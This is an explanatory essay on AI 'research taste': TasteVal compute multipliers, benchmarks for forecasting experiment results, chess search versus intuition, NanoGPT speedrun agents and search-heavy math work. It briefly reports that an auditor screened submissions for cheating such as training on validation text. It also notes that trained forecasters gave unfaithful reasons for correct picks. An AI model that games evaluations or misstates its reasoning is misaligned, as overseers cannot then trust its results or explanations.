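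The compute multiplier is also very sensitive to small differences in error where the expert's curve is nearly flat. Suppose the expert's error fell only from 4.11 to 4.10 in the last 20 of 40 hours. A model that was at 4.10 after 20 hours would get a multiplier of 2 for a lead of only 0.01, which a lucky run could produce. Multipliers for the same model often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they trust the trend more than any single model's figure.

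The trend was fairly robust to changes in the analysis. Changing the fitting method, the set of models or the reference runs gave typical doubling times between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Budgets below 40 hours gave longer doubling times, but these stayed within the original interval as long as the budget was at least 10 hours.

### How the experts and the models worked

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied from run to run. They later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that determines the random parts of a run.

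In the nine-language task, a careful researcher could train on the equal-share selection three times, shuffling the documents differently each time. If the errors were 4.50, 4.52 and 4.53, she would know that a 0.01 drop in error after applying a filter could be due to shuffling alone. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than the experts at deciding whether a result is significant.

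The experts usually changed one thing per experiment, whereas Fable 5.1 put several training runs into a single experiment, so the number of experiments is a poor measure of how much each side tried. The best human attempts contained about twice as many proposals as Fable 5.1's, but one of Fable's proposals could contain several comparisons. Bundling also made it harder to give up on an idea partway. The experts cancelled an average of 5.4 experiments per run, while Fable 5.1 cancelled 0.6, usually only because something had broken.

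So models with weaker habits in one part of experimental taste still matched or beat the baseline overall. They may have had better first ideas, or the habits may have mattered little because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the scoring to have low noise. In research with noisier results, failing to repeat runs would probably do more harm. The multiplier combines designing experiments with interpreting them, so it cannot measure either skill separately.

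Jaffe and Sherburn also examined how original the solutions were. They had another model, Fable 5.0, search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes. For the nine-language task, the classes might look like this:

| Class | Definition | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | An existing recipe with adjusted settings | Equal shares with a better learning rate |
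| Composed | A new combination of published parts | A published quality filter joined to a published rule for sharing out tokens |
| Modified | At least one published part with a changed structure | A quality filter rebuilt to judge paragraphs by their neighbours |
| Invented | At least one part that appears nowhere in the literature | A selection rule based on a principle nobody has published |

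None of the 540 submissions was Invented. The labeller also checked roughly 1,600 experiments from the most efficient tenth of runs, including failed and rejected ideas, and found none that were Invented. Submissions from inefficient runs (multipliers below 0.5) were mostly Tuned, and those from more efficient runs were mostly Composed.

The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified, so the labels don't show that models are less original than experts. A forty-hour task on a well-defined problem may simply reward combining known methods well, for both people and models.

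That raises a different doubt about what the score measures. Combining published methods is easier for someone who knows many of them, and a language model has read far more papers than an expert can in 16 hours of preparation. Part of the models' advantage may come from remembering the literature, which is knowledge people have already put into words. Giving both sides the same summary of relevant methods before they start would help show how large that part is.

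### Checking the division of labour

A Researcher who cannot see the code might miss something she would have noticed while writing it. To find out whether this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the intervals are wide enough that a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Working alone, the model trained about three times as often, scored its work about half as often, and cost about half as much. It was also slightly more likely to pursue improvements in the validation score that were due to chance.

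This check covered one model and no people. An expert who is used to reading her own code and logs may lose more from the split than a model does. The experts wanted to know more about what the Coder was doing. In a typical human run, they asked 28 questions of the Liaison, another AI model that answered questions about the Coder's progress. Models asked questions in 69% of their runs, typically four.

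Opus 4.8 wrote the code both times, so the comparison also doesn't show how much the scores depend on the choice of Coder. A related study suggests that the choice may matter. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose a total of 415 small follow-up experiments. One of two other agents then tried to carry out each experiment, including those the proposer had ranked last. A panel of three AI auditors judged 18% of the experiments carried out by Opus 5.5 unsound, compared with 3% of those carried out by GPT-6.1 Sol. The two agents worked on different experiments, which may explain part of the gap.

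Giving every Researcher the same Coder is fair in one sense, but some Researchers may still work better with that Coder than others. For example, a Coder might more easily follow experiments described by a model from the same company. Running the same Researchers with a second Coder would show whether their ranking changes.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for cheating, such as training on the validation text. They had an AI auditor examine every submission, and discarded those whose violations they could confirm by hand. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0.

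### Hiding the score

In the normal test, the Researcher gets a score after each submission, based on text similar to the final test's. In real research, people often have to build their own measure of progress first. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation set, the scores and the scoring method, and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed.

In the nine-language task, this would mean working out that the score probably rewards clean text and deciding how much weight to give Zulu compared with Mandarin. A researcher who guessed that common languages counted for more would spend her 40 hours improving the wrong thing.

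The compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models lost a little over half their efficiency, but with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. Both built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly.

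The experts in this comparison could see the score. Without it, their efficiency might also have halved, leaving the models' relative position unchanged, or it might have fallen less, because experts have more practice with vague goals. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore treat the lower figures as the minimum that models would score against experts under the same conditions. Testing experts with the score hidden would be especially informative, because that version tests a part of judgement that the normal version doesn't require.

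### Is it a test of taste?

TasteVal does not test the ability to choose a problem. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that forecasts based on their trend will overestimate the speed of progress if that ability improves more slowly than experimental taste.

Kanke left more of that choice to the models by giving them a paper but no question to answer. AI reviewers judged that 66% of the resulting experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction. Each model also ranked its five proposals before anyone ran them. The model's first choice matched the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. That was not clearly better than taking whichever experiment the model had written down first. The rankings did not affect which experiments were run, and Kanke had no human comparison, so people might do no better. Still, the result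 suggests that thinking of good experiments and picking the best of them are separate skills, which TasteVal measures together.

The feedback is also unusually quick and clear. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, and every task fits on one processor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists ambiguous objectives, longer time horizons, coordination across projects and messier feedback among the features that benchmarks fail to capture. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks on 16 such factors. The average was 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for an established set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But they acknowledge that they assigned the ratings themselves and that the factors their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research.

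They also give reasons why the test may understate what models can do. They made little effort to find the best software and instructions for the models, and companies may not yet be training models specifically for experimental taste. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123, including a salary of $119 an hour, and they suggest that models could do much better with an expert's budget. That is plausible, since extra money could pay for more thinking within the same 40 hours of computing, and making Opus 5.0 think for longer did raise its multiplier, though not by a statistically clear amount. A laboratory would care about a thirtyfold difference in cost, but that difference doesn't show that models choose better experiments.

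The human results are the hardest part of the comparison to interpret. Using the best expert attempt on each task sets a demanding standard, because a model's score averages all its attempts. But with 24 experts on eight tasks, there were only three per task, and Jaffe and Sherburn report large differences between the experts. They also tested no able beginners, so their results do not show how much experience helps on these tasks.

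A larger pool of experts would probably have produced a stronger baseline. If experts' efficiency follows a bell curve in which one standard deviation is a doubling, the best of three experts would be 0.85 doublings above the average on a typical task, and the best of ten would be 1.54 above it. This difference would make the baseline about 1.6 times as efficient and lower Opus 5.5's multiplier from 2.3 to about 1.4. If experts differ less than this, the multiplier would fall less. Using ten experts per task instead of three would take 56 more attempts and cost about $510,000, based on the average cost per attempt.

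## Can experts or models foresee which experiments will succeed?

Before the researcher in the nine-language task spends two hours testing a spam filter, she could write down the error she expects, then compare it with the result. This is the most direct test of research intuition because it needs no panel of experts or rubric to score her judgement. A prediction also takes only minutes and needs no code, so a tester can collect hundreds, and luck on any single one matters little.

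Predicting results is only part of research taste, because someone has to think of an experiment before anyone can predict its result, and an experiment whose outcome is certain isn't worth running. But successful predictions would show that research contains regularities a person or a model can learn. Such regularities are the first of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trustworthy intuition.

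### Two published ideas, one winner

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) turns published papers into a forecasting test. Each question describes a goal, such as getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and two methods that one paper compared. The forecaster predicts which method did better on most of the benchmarks. The test has 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after June 2024, the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the study's main model.

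Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 of the pairs. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote in each group of five was right on 48.9% of the pairs overall, which is about chance. The system built by Wen and colleagues scored 64.4% on the same pairs and 77% on the full set. It combined GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a program that found and summarised related papers.

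The experts agreed only slightly more than chance on which ideas would work. An expert's answer matched the majority of her group 75.1% of the time. Random guessing in a group of five would produce a match 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

The percentages make the system's lead over the experts look more certain than it is. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right and the experts got 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic, picked after the results were known, raises the experts' score to 27. On 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, which no model could have read about, the system got 21 right, a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in twelve.

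Wen and colleagues also report that models without the special training did no better than guessing. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 51.9%. But the researchers scored models more harshly than people. A model answered each question twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and got no credit if its answers disagreed. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%, and guessing could reach 50% only if the two answers always agreed. GPT-4.1's score may therefore reflect some real ability.

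### Right answers without good reasons

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) showed that a small model can learn the same skill. Its dataset has 11,488 pairs built from Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by benchmark score. Qwen3-8B, an open model that can run on one graphics processor, scored 20% before training and 77.1% after. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training. All three scores use the two-order rule, so random guessing would score 25%.

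Not all of this is foresight. Mule and colleagues drew the training and test ideas from the same years, so the model may have learned which kinds of method did well in that period. On 705 newer pairs from outside language processing, the trained model scored 45.7%, almost the same as GPT-5. But another version scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test, so some of the skill carries over to a dataset that other people built.

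Both studies also tried to train models to write out their reasoning. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to do this before answering, its accuracy fell from 77% to 48%. One model in Mule and colleagues' study stopped producing coherent reasons partway through training but still picked the right idea 72.7% of the time. Another began to give recency as a reason for its choices, although the descriptions of the ideas had no dates.

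This looks like Polanyi's idea that we know more than we can tell, but the training rewarded correct answers and did nothing to keep the reasons accurate. There may be good reasons that these models never learned to state. The results show that a tester should not judge foresight by how convincing the explanation sounds.

### Predicting the size of an effect

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) later tested much stronger models and asked them to predict a score instead of choosing between two ideas. Three AI models proposed and carried out 288 changes to working solutions for eight old Kaggle competitions. One change added a second model to a solution and averaged the two models' predictions, which cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361. Five AI models then predicted each new score from the task, the existing code and its score,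 and the proposed change.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the five models, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. Its accuracy depended heavily on the task, with an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

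Bansal and colleagues calculate how much such accuracy helps someone choose among many ideas. If gains follow a bell curve, the idea that the model ranks first will on average achieve √R² of the best idea's gain over the average idea. For Opus 5.5 that is √0.49, or 70%. However, the 82% probably overstates the model's accuracy on real projects, because they asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. Deliberately harmful changes may be easier to recognise than promising ideas that fail, and they are rare in real projects. No people took this test.

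*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people and models can tell from descriptions which of three recipes for training a small neural network on an artificial dataset will give the best result. It includes only questions with a clear winner across ten random seeds. The leading models chose correctly about 76% of the time on 500 questions. Ten machine-learning researchers, who each answered 50 of them, averaged 51%, and the best scored 66%. Guessing would give 33%, so the researchers clearly had some skill, which fits the expectation that people can learn to judge training runs.

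The models' accuracy depended heavily on how the recipes differed. When only the optimizer differed (the procedure that adjusts the network during training), leading models were right 85 to 87% of the time. When only the network's structure differed, most of them scored 58 to 61%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 38%. The best human score on these structure questions was 65%, though a set of 50 questions would include only about 17 of them.

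Giving the models more time to reason rarely changed their answers, as one would expect if they were recognising familiar recipes. But they may not have recognised the right cues. Ren and colleagues made pairs of questions that differed only in the dataset. The models changed their choice in just 6 to 23% of the pairs, and where the new dataset changed the winner, their accuracy fell to 46–50%.

A few rules also capture part of the skill. A list of 20 principles, which Claude Opus 5 had compiled from other questions, raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 67.6%. A decision rule based mainly on the expected size of the network's training steps scored 78.2%, slightly above every model. Ren and colleagues had access to the benchmark when they developed that rule, so its score may be a little inflated. Still, a formula also outperformed Goldberg's clinicians, and a tester who compared models only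 with people would have missed the rule's advantage.

### How much of a result is luck?

Nobody can predict a result perfectly if the same experiment gives a different score each time. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this limit in a prediction test run alongside TasteVal's main comparison. They took 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of the tasks. Models read an experiment's description and the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt, then predicted the experiment's score.

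A miss of 0.04 is large if a project's scores barely change, but small if they vary widely. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore divided each miss by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt. Suppose the researcher's first three scores are 4.50, 4.40 and 4.46. They changed by 0.10 and then 0.06, or 0.08 on average. If she predicts 4.40 for her next experiment and gets 4.36, her scaled error is 0.04 ÷ 0.08, or 0.5.

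Predicting that each experiment would repeat the last score gave an average scaled error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. To find the lowest possible error, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds. Even a forecaster who knew the true average result of every experiment would have had an error of 0.211, because results vary between runs. The real limit is somewhat higher, since they did not count variation in how the Coder implements the same description.

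The best models have closed about half the distance from 0.608 to 0.211, so their error is about 0.41. These figures give a rough measure of environment validity. If the errors all have about the same bell shape, we can square them to estimate how much of the variation each forecaster accounts for. A forecaster with an error of 0.41 accounts for 1 − (0.41 ÷ 0.608)², or about 55%.

| Forecast | Scaled error | Variation accounted for (rough) |
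|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 0.608 | 0% |
| Repeat the best score so far | 0.561 | 15% |
| Best models | about 0.41 | about 55% |
| Perfect knowledge of the average result | at least 0.211 | at most 88% |

The predictability of these experiments should lie between about 55%, the level reached by the best forecaster so far, and about 88%, the limit set by noise. By comparison, the best weighting of test scores in Goldberg's study accounted for about 21% of the variation in diagnoses. By this measure, choosing the next experiment on a well-defined AI task is far more learnable than diagnosing patients from a questionnaire.

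That conclusion applies to tasks designed to have little noise, where forecasters could see a series of earlier scores. The maximum possible accuracy would be lower in research with noisier measurements. The test shows how much there is to learn about predicting results, but because no people made these predictions, it doesn't measure how much of that experts have learned.

The models' error has fallen steadily but not quickly, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If Jaffe and Sherburn's trend continued, 90% of the gap would close by October 2030. The compute multiplier of the leading models, by contrast, has recently doubled every three months. The two measures use different scales, and a slightly better forecast may save a lot of computing time, but the difference in pace suggests that better prediction is not the only reason the multiplier has risen.

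### Forecasting one's own experiments

In most of these tests, someone else had chosen the experiments. Kanke's rTaste comes closer to a researcher's situation, because its six models judged 415 small experiments that they had proposed themselves after reading seven recent papers. For each experiment, the model specified a measurement and a threshold, and gave the probability that the result would pass the threshold. Other agents attempted even the lowest-ranked experiments, so Kanke could check nearly all the forecasts.

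AI judges rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. They considered only 73 of those to be both a step beyond the original paper and something few researchers would have listed as a follow-up.

Kanke scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. A 70% forecast for an experiment that passes scores 0.3², or 0.09, so lower is better. The models averaged 0.192, a fifth lower than the 0.240 that would have been scored by giving every experiment the pass rate from the other six papers.

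Nearly half of that improvement could come from knowing which model had set the threshold. GPT-6 Astra set strict thresholds, and 20% of its experiments passed, compared with 55% of Claude Fable 5.1's. A forecaster who used each model's overall pass rate as the prediction for all its experiments would have scored about 0.218, although nobody knew those rates beforehand. In one case, four agents tested the same hypothesis and all four results supported it, but only three passed. Those three had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth had set it at 8.

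Models that had designed an experiment were also little better at forecasting its result than fresh copies of the same models. The copies saw only the original paper and the five proposals, and had not searched the literature or looked at the code. Kanke points out that the study's design may partly explain the small difference, because each proposal had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out.

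The models' rankings of their own proposals were less convincing than the forecasts. A model's first choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick was, but only 3 percentage points more often than the experiment the model had written down first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). Models tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank them highest. First choices passed their thresholds 47% of the time and last choices 29%, so the models may have ranked experiments partly by how likely they were to pass.

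Predicted success is a poor basis for choosing experiments, because half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. For example, a researcher would learn as much from clear evidence that repeating the Zulu text is harmless as from clear evidence that it does harm.

The reliability of these findings depends on the three AI auditors. In a check on one paper, another model planted a known fault in copies of ten experiments. The auditors caught eight of the ten faulty copies and wrongly flagged none of the originals. They agreed moderately well about an experiment's value, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but much less about whether it had followed its plan (0.09 to 0.32). The auditors rated value after seeing the results, which may have favoured experiments that came out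 as hoped. Two of the three auditors were also among the models Kanke tested.

The study also covers only seven papers, all on language processing, and Kanke left out work that needed large training runs. Experiments from the same paper have much in common, so the 415 experiments provide far less independent evidence than 415 unrelated ones would. The interval around the 3-point advantage is wide enough to be consistent with either a useful ability to rank experiments or no ability at all.

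### Predictable for whom?

Experiments in other sciences are often much harder to predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), Sehwag, Lau and colleagues asked models and experts in the relevant fields to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models got 14 to 26% right and experts about 20%. The questions included multiple choice, explanations and numerical estimates, so there is no single chance rate to compare these scores with.

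The experts were much better than the models at recognising which experiments they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very feasible). Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the lowest-rated questions to about 80% on the highest. Models rated the questions too, but were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The models were more accurate on the questions that experts rated as more feasible. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at judging which questions they can answer correctly.

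Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence therefore needs some qualification. These scientists could seldom foresee a result, but their sense of when they could was informative. That sense may also help more in choosing experiments than a slightly better forecast would, because a researcher can use it to judge which results she can safely assume and which she has to test.

In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to predict 469 effects from 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, although they overestimated the size of the effects. People and language models have both seen many examples of how Americans respond to things they read, but they have no comparable experience of a new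 chemical reaction.

Experience with the particular setting also matters in AI research. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much various changes would help, first without earlier results and then with results from the same setting. The average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, earlier results raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.89 at the model's lowest level of reasoning effort, while switching to the highest level without those results raised it only to 0.65.

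Results from other settings helped less, and could mislead. Variants of an optimizer called Muon had mostly improved results elsewhere, so a simple method that predicted from the most similar past experiments predicted that one variant would improve the score of Nanochat, a small language model, by 0.018. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change worsened its score by 0.036. Opus 5, given no earlier results, had predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035.

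AI experiments with quick and clear scores thus seem predictable enough for intuition to form, at least in systems that can study thousands of results. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used such predictions to choose which experiments a research agent should run, and the agent matched its usual 24-hour result in about 15 hours.

The evidence that human experts can foresee which experiments will succeed is mixed. They did better than chance at predicting results for training recipes but not for published ideas, and in both tests they judged unfamiliar projects without seeing earlier results. Wang and colleagues' findings suggest that forecasts are weakest under those conditions. A fairer comparison would give an expert and a model the same hundred results from one project and ask both to predict the next twenty. It would still reveal little about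 how well either chooses problems, because the outcome of that choice may take years to appear.

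## Can large amounts of search replace intuition?

A researcher with poor hunches can still succeed if she has time to try enough of them. Suppose each attempt takes t hours and succeeds with probability p, regardless of how earlier attempts went. She needs 1/p attempts on average, so each success takes an average of t/p hours. An expert who spends 10 hours on each attempt and succeeds one time in five averages 50 hours per success. So does a beginner who spends one hour on each attempt and succeeds one time in fifty. A test that reports only the final result cannot distinguish the expert from the beginner.

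The expert and the beginner no longer tie if the time per attempt changes. If each attempt also needs a 10-hour experiment, the expert needs 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 hours per success and the beginner needs 11 ÷ 0.02 = 550. If a computer instead makes the beginner's attempts in a hundredth of the original time, each success takes half an hour, and the expert's better judgement hardly matters. The model also assumes that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, stays the same from one attempt to the next, which is often false.

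### Fast chess

Blitz chess offers a way to separate recognition from search because each player has only about five minutes for the whole game, which removes most of the time for search. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, reasoned that if skill depended mainly on search, blitz results should be a poor predictor of a player's ordinary rating. In three samples of blitz tournaments, the results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings, although the players had less than 5% of the normal time.

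Gobet and Simon had drawn a similar conclusion from Garry Kasparov's matches against several masters at once, in which his rating fell only from 2750 to 2646. Van Harreveld and colleagues disputed this in 2007, pointing out that such a drop would have moved the world's strongest player to about 60th place (recounted in Vidulich and Tsang, 2026, *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*).

Vidulich and Tsang also compared how 20 grandmasters played in standard and blitz games. The players had met in both kinds of tournament at Wijk aan Zee in 1998 or 1999, with an average of three minutes per move in the standard games and 7.5 seconds in blitz. A chess program measured how much worse each move was than the best one available. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 of a pawn in standard games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

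Both findings can be true because Burns measured how players compare with one another, while Vidulich and Tsang measured how much thinking time improves each player's moves. If hurrying worsens everyone's play by about the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. A high correlation is also weak evidence for recognition, because someone who searches well in three minutes may also search well in seven seconds.

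Other studies suggest that strong players search when they need to. Moxley and colleagues (summarised by Vidulich and Tsang) gave players five minutes to find the best move while thinking aloud. The stronger players kept the first move they mentioned in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of difficult ones. They may also have searched before mentioning that first move, since *Intuition in chess* reports that players typically spend a couple of minutes familiarising themselves with a position before they propose anything. De Groot's finding that masters search no more than weaker players has held up only partly. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports that later studies, which included weaker players than his, consistently found that stronger players searched more.

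### Programs that look only once

With a chess program, a tester can switch search off completely. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network to rate each legal move without working through the replies. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. They also had several programs play one another with and without search. Two of them, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, had learned by playing against themselves.

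| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search (400 simulations per move) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

Search raised Leela's rating by 440, enough to score about 93% in games against the version without search. AlphaZero with search (2470) was only slightly stronger than Leela without it (2418), which is a real example of the tie between the beginner and the expert. A tester who saw only the ratings would not know that AlphaZero relied on search and Leela on better first judgements.

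The fast network's judgement came from search. Ruoss and colleagues trained it on about 15 billion move ratings from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that searches. Producing those ratings one after another would have taken about 8,864 days. A system that learns from the results of enough search can therefore develop something like intuition.

A chess network can still look ahead when its search is switched off. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that Leela's network represents future moves internally while choosing its current move. In positions with a single best line, they could read the best move two turns ahead from these representations with 92% accuracy. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of positions up to seven moves ahead and of several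 alternative lines.

This look-ahead can fail. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 29% and another move 36%. Even a shallow search would have found the mate. The strongest engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. These ratings are on a different scale from the ones above.

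### A blitz test for research

A research test can limit the number of experiments, the amount of thinking before each one, both, or neither. These four designs measure different mixtures of skill.

| | Little thinking allowed | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Few experiments** | Mostly recognition | Recognition and reasoning |
| **Many experiments** | Mostly trial and error | Everything a researcher can do |

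Limiting experiments is enough to separate experts from beginners. With the 20 experiments that fit into the nine-language task, someone whose ideas work one time in five has a 99% chance of at least one success, compared with 33% for someone whose ideas work one time in fifty. To isolate recognition, the tester would also have to limit thinking, for example by showing people and models 50 half-finished projects, allowing two minutes for each, and running whatever experiment they suggest. A model might still look ahead within those two minutes, as the chess networks show, but it could not write out a long chain of reasoning.

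TasteVal belongs in the top right of the table because thinking doesn't count toward its 40 hours of computing time. The experts also had plenty of time to think, and worked a median of 67 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn varied the amount of thinking for one model, Opus 5.0. Its compute multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. It proposed 19, 25 and 22 experiments per run at these settings, so it gained little from extra trials and more from choosing or interpreting them better. The version that had to keep working between experiments cost 53% more than the maximum setting. It was 1.38 times as efficient on six tasks, but the 95% confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes both no improvement and a doubling.

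Opus 5.0 at low effort had almost the same multiplier (0.58) as GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort (0.59). This resembles the near-tie between Leela and AlphaZero, though the confidence intervals are wide and the two companies' effort settings may not be comparable. A tester comparing the models' intuition would learn more from the low settings than from the maximum ones.

### Hundreds of variants

The NanoGPT speedrun shows what happens when agents can run far more experiments. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. The record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026.

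METR (2026) used the contest to introduce the expenditure horizon, the budget below which an agent achieves more improvement than people would with the same money, and above which it achieves less. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that people need about 16 hours of work to make training 1% faster, which costs roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of their experiments, to improve on a record from March 2026.

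Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a 4% speedup. Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon, the amount at which the model and the people would have made the same gain, was $3,300, for a speedup of about 1.3%. GPT-5.5's was $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the solutions.

GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", but praised one by GPT-5.5 that sped up data loading. The model found it by timing the steps of its own training runs, so not all of its progress came from blind trial and error.

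The two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But most of their time also went to ideas that failed. One spent about 20 hours tinkering before finding the first sign of a single improvement. So the experts were searching too, with fewer and more varied attempts.

The dollar figures depend heavily on how much people would need to spend to gain 1%. If they needed $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would shrink to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would grow to $14,400. METR's agents also ran experiments inefficiently, but METR thinks that cheaper experiments would not have raised the final speedup much. If so, the agents were limited by a lack of ideas that worked rather than by money.

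### Low apples and high apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this pattern by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them. An agent picks faster but can reach only the low ones, which make up a share λ of the total. In their model, the share of apples left is:

apples left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

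Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each group finds apples it can reach. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

For example, suppose that 40% of the apples are low and that agents find them five times as fast as people do. If r_H is 1 for every $10,000 spent, people and agents working separately would make this progress:

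| Money spent | Found by people | Found by agents |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 18% | 25% |
| $4,400 | 36% | 36% |
| $8,800 | 59% | 40% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 40% |

The expenditure horizon is $4,400. Spending another $4,400 on the agent adds only 4 percentage points, because it has already picked nearly all the apples it can reach. In the simpler model, p falls as the low apples run out and is zero for the high ones, so reducing c doesn't help the agent get them.

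Quick trials work well while easy improvements remain. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent make about 700 changes to a small training program, with a five-minute run for each. About 20 of the changes (roughly 3%) helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by about 11%. The agent found about one useful change for every three hours of computing. If each run had taken a day, it would have needed about 35 days for each useful change.

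Better models may find improvements that earlier ones missed. In TasteVal, only 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving their solution after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted results against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than the human experts at every budget they observed, so it had no expenditure horizon to measure. This doesn't contradict the NanoGPT result, because the TasteVal tasks were new and had more easy improvements left than the NanoGPT record, which already reflected two years of work.

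### Four thousand open problems

Mathematics is unusually well suited to large amounts of search, because an attempt needs no laboratory and a computer can check a fully formal proof. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). On 6 October 2026, the company released 722 manuscripts by the model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of them within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

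This gives a p of about 9%, counting partial progress as success. For c, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. That estimate may not include failed attempts. If they took as much computing as successful ones, the model used the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro for each problem on which it made progress.

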